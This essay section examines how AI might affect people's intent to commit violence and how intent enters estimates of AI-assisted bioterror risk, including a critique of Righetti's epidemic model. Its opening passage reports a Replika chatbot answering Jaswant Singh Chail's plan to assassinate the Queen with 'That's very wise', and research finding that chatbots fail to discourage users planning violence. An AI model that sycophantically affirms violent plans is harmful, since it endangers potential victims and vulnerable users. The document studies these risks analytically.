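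### Jaswant Singh Chail and his chatbot

A chatbot might affect intent more directly, by what it tells a person who is thinking about violence. The most cited case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He had created a partner called Sarai on the companion app Replika and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, as Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) reported for the BBC. When he wrote that he intended to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "That's very wise", according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. It also replied yes when he asked whether he would be able to do it.

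Gizmodo reported the prosecution's claim that Chail had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai. The dates that the judge set out make this doubtful. They come from Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*:

| Date | What Chail did |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Formed the plan, by his own account to a psychiatrist |
| February to April 2021 | Applied to several military and police units, partly to get closer to the royal family |
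| September 2021 | Searched online for where the royals spend Christmas |
| 9 November 2021 | Bought the crossbow |
| 2 December 2021 | Joined Replika |
| 25 December 2021 | Entered the castle grounds and gave himself up |

Chail therefore had a motive, a target and a weapon before he had a chatbot. He admitted lying in his journal, and told one psychiatrist that he had overstated how long he had been planning, so his account of early 2021 may not be reliable. But the crossbow purchase is documented. The chatbot cannot have given him the idea, though it may well have strengthened his resolve in the last three weeks. A psychiatrist who treated him thought a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Chail also expected to be united with Sarai after death, and called this quite a big motivating factor.

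The chatbot's replies did not all encourage the attack. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, it answered that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. This explanation was convenient for him, and he repeated "I am here to kill the Queen" when the officer challenged him. Still, if his account is even partly true, the same chatbot helped to push him towards an attack and to stop him from completing it. Its replies showed no consistent aim and mostly went along with whatever he said. He was also psychotic at the time and believed the app might be an angel, so his case is a poor guide to how chatbots affect most people.

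### Research on chatbots and radicalisation

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has used the Chail case to warn of a "closed loop of terrorist radicalisation", DIGIT reported. He is concerned that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. According to Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, Hall also worries about a "terrorist chatbot" that extremists would build to win people over. In both cases someone could adopt extreme beliefs without meeting an extremist. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that the usual surveillance may miss this because it looks for extremists on the channels they use.

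Researchers have so far studied the chatbots more than the people who use them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) examines how chatbots respond as a user moves from curiosity and grievance to firmer extremist beliefs, including antisemitism and misogyny. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found in 2026 that nine out of ten leading chatbots failed to reliably discourage users who were planning violence. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives bad replies, but not how often those replies change what anyone does.

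The best experiment on people suggests the opposite. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Believing a conspiracy theory is different from planning murder, and companion apps aren't instructed to argue against their users' beliefs. But the result shows that talking to a chatbot doesn't inevitably make people more extreme, and that the effect depends a good deal on how the developer sets it up.

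Cases from court records will tend to make chatbots look worse than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people a year tell a chatbot about a serious wish to attack someone, and that the replies lead 50 of them to attack and talk 100 out of it. Chatbots would have prevented a net 50 attacks, but the public would hear only about the 50 they encouraged. The true numbers could just as easily be reversed. AI companies could learn a lot by comparing what users say after encouraging and discouraging replies, which seems more urgent than more tests with invented users.

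### AI as a cause of anger

*Beyond Misuse* (Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, CTC Sentinel, 2026) argues that AI may also give people a new reason for violence, whether or not they use it. It groups the possible grievances under the economy, the power of the state, and personal and social life. They share an "accountability gap". When an automated system takes away a worker's job or a claimant's benefits, for example, no particular person made the decision. People who can't find the person responsible may attack a visible target instead, such as a chief executive, a councillor who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself. The article adds that AI is changing society faster than laws and welfare systems can adapt, so legitimate ways to complain seem closed.

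His examples come from the same week in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". On 10 April a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he would burn it down and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying a list of AI executives and investors with their home addresses. Both Gibson and Altman survived.

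The overall numbers are small. In September 2025 the consultancy RANE, in *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, knew of only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. By April 2026 Veilleux-Lepage counted "less than a handful" of alleged attackers among the hundreds of millions of people with the grievances he describes. He therefore accepts that grievance alone explains very little, and claims only that it is a necessary background for the few who turn violent.

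Counts that include sabotage are higher. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a widespread series of attacks on technology in Europe and North America, including an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres. The same month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials across the United States. By October, the movement had become visible enough for *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) to compare its emergence with that of earlier terrorist causes.

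Nearly all of this is intimidation or damage to property, and even Moreno-Gama's alleged threat was against the staff of one company. Someone who attacks an AI company out of fear of human extinction has an obvious reason not to start an epidemic. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in three months in 1811, are a closer precedent than Aum.

Among the future attackers Veilleux-Lepage expects, two kinds would be more capable. One is a disillusioned AI researcher who acts out of guilt about the work. The other attacks AI infrastructure to prove that it is badly protected and so force governments to act, a motive similar to the one investigators attributed to Ivins. Either might have skills and access that few terrorists have, but neither would need to kill many people. The greater danger is probably someone who shares Kaczynski's view that industrial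 society must collapse, however many people die.

Warnings about AI are also part of this problem. Moreno-Gama had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, a fear many researchers share. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) partly blame the industry's own talk, because describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. But almost everyone who hears these claims stays peaceful, and The Soufan Center (2026) notes that many groups worried about AI have distanced themselves from the violence. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating critics of AI as potential extremists would confirm their belief that nobody will listen, and could lead to more violence.

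## Putting intent into a risk estimate

A risk estimate needs a figure for how many people would try to start an epidemic. If intent can change, it also needs a figure for how many more would try once doing so became easier. Righetti supplies both in a 2025 model that converts the results of AI companies' safety tests into an annual chance of an epidemic and an expected number of deaths. Most of his work concerns capability, but the result also depends heavily on intent, for which he has some of the weakest evidence.

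### Six numbers and three populations

The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who release a virus that goes on to kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out accidents, states, larger groups and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. It multiplies six numbers:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment;
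2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as getting materials and avoiding the police;
4. the share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of effort;
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. He then imagines a future AI system without safeguards. In a three-month laboratory trial, it would let an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates make a virus about as complex as influenza. It would also help them write an attack plan that expert judges would rate satisfactory.

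The table uses the values in his summary. The figures for able people and expected attacks come from multiplying those values. Where AI changes a value, the second figure is the one with AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
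| People able to do it | 20,100, then 40,200 | 66,000, then 726,000 | 66,000, then 660,000 |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060, then 0.0121 | 0.0020, then 0.0436 | 0.0007, then 0.0132 |

The expected attacks add up to about 0.0087 a year at present and 0.069 with AI. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% at present and 1.4% with AI.

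His published results are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because they are medians from a simulation that draws each number at random from a range, multiplies the draws together and repeats this 100,000 times. Some of the values in the table are closer to averages, and when a range has a long upper tail, the average is well above the median. The gap is widest for deaths. He takes 2.5 million as the average toll of such an epidemic, from a range of 100,000 to 10 million, but the median of that range is nearer one million. Direct multiplication gives about 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it, while he publishes 2,000 and 14,000. Expected deaths are by definition an average, so the larger figures are arguably better for comparing with other causes of death.

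The summary also misleadingly describes the row for practical success as the percentage of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The calculation uses it as the percentage who succeed, which is clearly what he means, since the main text argues that biologists would do better than others at the practical side. Taking the label literally gives the same 0.17% without AI, by coincidence, but 2.4% with it. The value for non-specialists is also inconsistent, at 33% in the summary and 26% in the detailed tables. Using 26% gives 1.1% with AI, close to the published figure.

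AI also changes who the likely attacker is. Biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk at present but 18% in the AI-assisted version of the estimate, where science graduates account for most of it. There are so many more graduates that a small change in their abilities or intentions affects the total risk more than a large change among biology PhDs.

### The doubling of intent

In this model, AI makes non-specialists more capable and also twice as likely to try. The rate of attempts rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year among science graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 among others. Righetti explains in a footnote that more people might be willing to make the attempt if they know that an AI greatly improves their chances. He offers no evidence for a factor of two rather than 1.2 or ten.

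If intent stays the same, the expected number of attacks with AI is 0.040 a year instead of 0.069, and the chance of an epidemic is about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. So nearly half of the modeled increase from AI comes from the assumption that more people would want to use it.

This could matter for policy. At the US government's figure of $8.75 million per life, the published increase of 12,000 deaths a year is worth about $105 billion. Righetti notes that this would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety policy, for which he uses a threshold of $100 billion. Without the doubling, the increase would be worth roughly $55 billion. (The policy also counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm, so a company couldn't dismiss the danger on this ground alone.)

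The direction of the change is reasonable, given the evidence from hijackings and British gas. But intent depends on how easy an attack seems, as al-Zawahiri's interest in germ weapons showed, so it needn't rise in proportion to what an AI can actually do. It might not rise at all if potential attackers never heard about the trial results.

Righetti acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on raising both capability and intent. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 if he raises only their intent, to one per million. They exceed 100,000 a year if he raises both.

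### Where the rates of intent come from

Righetti estimated intent in four ways, and the results differ enormously.

**Past CBRN cases.** START's database lists 13 cases since 1993 in which individuals pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. Of those whose education is known, at least half had a degree. Six or seven cases among about 21 million science graduates over 30 years gives a rate of roughly 0.01 per million a year. Rose Hadshar's list of those who might have turned to an epidemic disease gives about 2.5 cases with a science degree since 1970, or 0.002 per million a year. Her only strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, and her possible ones included al-Qaeda, Islamic State and RISE. These cases are an odd basis for estimating a rate among loners, because they were all organisations and the model excludes Aum by definition.

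The main text gives a rate of about 32 publicly listed plots to assassinate an American president per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million a year. An appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million a year, which is 32 times lower. The appendix is right, because an average of 175 million adults since the Second World War gives about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that total is one per 430 million. The mistake matters because Righetti uses the assassination rate as a rough guide to the rate of epidemic terrorism, which he also thinks is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. Public mass shootings in the United States occur at about one per 66 million adults a year, so a tenth of that rate would be 0.0015 per million.

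**Beliefs.** He estimated from the size of online communities that about 450,000 Americans hold beliefs, such as hatred of humanity or some kinds of radical environmentalism, that in an extreme form might justify an epidemic. He then used data on jihadists, the far right and environmental protesters to guess how many would accept violence, how many of those would act, and how many would choose a disease. His middle estimate is one attempt every ten years in the United States, or about 0.0005 per million adults a year, with a range from 0.00003 to 0.008. He considers this an underestimate because it leaves out people without an ideology. But it also counts members of internet forums, many of whom are surely joking.

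**Surveys.** Experts and forecasters gave answers of up to 100 per million a year. For biology PhDs, the typical answer was about 10 per million. With that figure in the model and everything else unchanged, the probability that PhDs alone would cause an epidemic is about 4% a year. When asked directly, the same respondents put the total risk from all human causes far lower, although for a larger epidemic. Righetti suspects that some misread the question, and rightly gives their answers little weight.

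The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of several million. He settles on yearly rates of 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others, each with a range spanning at least a factor of 100. Over a 45-year working life, the rate for science graduates adds up to about 1.4 per million, close to Bostrom's guess of one in a million.

These rates look high beside most of his own evidence. The appendix's best guess is one person in a billion a year, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the rate he uses for science graduates and a tenth of the rate he uses for others. If people try at the model's rates whether or not they can succeed, between two and three people a year should be spending at least a month trying to make an epidemic virus, but hardly any such attempts have become public.

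Righetti argues in defence that databases miss many attempts. But the estimate then depends heavily on the adjustment for missing cases, which can't be checked against public data. He thinks governments may hold private information that could be used to check it.

The next table shows how much the assumption matters. Each row changes only the rates of intent and multiplies out the model again.

| Assumption about intent | Annual chance of an epidemic without AI | With AI |
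|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates, doubled by AI for non-specialists | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| The same rates, unchanged by AI | 0.17% | 0.8% |
| Biology PhDs no more inclined than science graduates; no change with AI | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| The appendix's 0.001 per million for both groups of non-specialists; no change with AI | 0.12% | 0.27% |
| Everyone's intent rises in proportion to their laboratory success | 0.17% | 6.6% |

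The third row is closer to Amodei's view that highly trained people have more to lose. Righetti instead assumes that biologists are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, because they know more about the option and have a better chance of success. If Amodei is right, the current risk is smaller, but AI multiplies it by about nine instead of five. In the fourth row, AI only doubles the risk, and nearly all of that comes from biologists.

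So we can't tell from the model whether this kind of AI would multiply the danger by two or by forty. The model does show that the disagreement between the capability and motive views is largely about one number, which nobody has measured well.

### How long people keep trying

Amodei's best objection to his own argument was that disturbed loners may lack the patience for months of work. Righetti estimates that about half of those still working give up each time the duration doubles. Of 100 people who put in one month, about 32 would last three months, 16 would last six, 8 would last a year and 4 would last two years.

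The evidence is thin but roughly consistent. Hadshar found that at least 23% of 13 CBRN plots lasted a year, as did at least 7% of 14 plots by lone attackers, most of which involved explosives. Both shares are minimums because arrests ended many of the plots. Experts and forecasters guessed 5–8%. Righetti also looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, which are among the few human projects with good data on giving up. Records of plots probably exaggerate persistence, because nobody notices a plotter who quits early. But people drawn to biological weapons might be unusually determined.

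If the estimate is about right, help that only raises the chance of success at the end of a long project adds much less risk than help that shortens the project. Forecasters in his survey thought a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. He calculated that 63% of the expected successes came from people who would work for at least a year.

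Suppose 100 people start working on a mass-casualty attack and success takes a year. Eight of them last that long, and each has a 7% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.56. An AI that doubled each person's chance would raise that number to 1.12. An AI that kept the chance at 7% but cut the work to three months would raise it to 2.24, because 32 people would last that long. Neither increase requires anyone to become more willing to kill or more patient.

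Righetti concludes that AI would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months, which would be hard, but his AI-assisted figures don't seem to fully reflect that difficulty. He adds the trial's ten percentage points to science graduates' success rate as if all of them would stay for three months, as paid volunteers in a trial might. If only 32% of non-specialists stayed that long and gained the benefit, the annual chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.4%, or 0.5% if intent also didn't double. The true figure should be somewhat higher than that, because people who continued for longer would gain more than the trial shows.

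### What other forecasters thought

Eleven people reviewed a draft of the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Six were specialists, including Gary Ackerman, and five were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median estimate for the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read his reasoning first, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. Some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

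The reviewers disagreed about intent. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued that they were more likely to. One expected the experience of Covid-19 to put people off biological weapons, while another thought that cuts to American science funding might be making scientists angrier. One had considered raising intent in the AI-assisted version but decided that this was "too speculative".

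*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey of people who had not seen the model. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the risk from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They were asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Judging by o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, models were already close to matching such a team in spring 2025.

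A fivefold rise is similar to what the model gives when intent stays constant, but this is weak support. The survey's question also covers accidents and attacks by states or organisations, and Righetti based his parameters partly on other answers from the same respondents.

The researchers returned to some of these questions after Active Site's trial found no significant advantage for novices using AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most respondents then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought the chance of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

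In the model, if non-specialists' laboratory success rises fivefold and nothing else changes, the annual risk only a little more than doubles, from 0.17% to 0.38%, because biologists account for most of the present risk and gain nothing. If non-specialists' intent doubles as well, the risk rises to nearly four times its present level. The forecasters' answer is therefore closer to the model's result when a better tool doesn't create many new attackers, although some forecasters may have been thinking of accidents and states, which help for novices would hardly affect.

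### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but the deadlines for some older ones have passed. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) asked specialists how likely various attacks were in the next five and ten years. Richard Lugar chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, and 85 experts took part, according to AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005).

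The experts' average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world was 16.4% within five years and 29.2% within ten, CBS News reported. A few very high answers raised the averages. The median for five years was 10%, according to Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005). Over ten years, the experts put the chance of a dirty bomb attack at 40% and of a major chemical or biological attack at more than 30%.

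The most alarming headline figure, reported by the NZ Herald, was a 70% risk of some attack with a weapon of mass destruction within a decade. Fox News explained that this figure came from compounding the separate answers, so no expert had to believe it. With chemical and biological attacks together at 30%, the chance of avoiding every type of attack is 0.708 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 30%. This assumes the attacks are independent. If the same conditions would make all of them more likely, they would tend to occur together or not at all, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 70%.

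No nuclear or major dirty bomb attack took place between the 70% forecast and 2015. But in 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the attack, and most governments blamed the Syrian state. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether a government's attack in a civil war counts. If it does, the forecast was right for a reason that has little to do with terrorists' motives, although Lugar had stressed the danger from "small, disaffected groups".

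Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. That is too harsh, since an event with a 16% chance usually doesn't happen. Even if every ten-year estimate had been exactly right, there was a 30% chance that none of these attacks would occur. Their absence over the decade is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the experts were too pessimistic about terrorists.

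A better reason for doubt is that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Averaging those answers with considered ones pushes the estimate of a rare event far too high. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-analysed the survey and found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%. The same habit could affect modern surveys about intent, where the plausible answers are in millionths and the difference between one in ten million and one in a billion is very hard to grasp intuitively.

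A well-known bet is even harder to interpret. In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that by the end of 2020, "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. No known terrorist attack came close to that number. Covid-19 exceeded it, and if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, Rees could claim to have won on "bioerror". Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. Whoever won, the result can't be used to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic, because the bet covered both attacks and accidents.

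### An approach without a separate figure for intent

Some risk analysts avoid estimating intent directly. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes involving AI, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a dirty bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened there.

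The simplest model assumes that catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate and that each causes a loss of random size. The total loss is the sum. The arrival rate combines the attacker's motive, skill and luck into one number, without separating them. This is convenient for an insurer, who needs to know only how often to expect a claim. The model also makes analysts consider attacks that have never happened, which is Carpenter and colleagues' main purpose.

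But including intent in a single rate doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. An underwriter still has to decide whether to expect an attack once a century or once every ten thousand years, and has no more evidence about attackers than Righetti had. A constant rate also rules out imitation, because it assumes that one attack doesn't make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues extend their model to risks that change over time. For deliberate attacks, that extension would need to let the rate depend on what potential attackers have recently seen succeed. Righetti suggests improving his own model in a similar way, by formally linking how likely people are to succeed to how likely they are to try.
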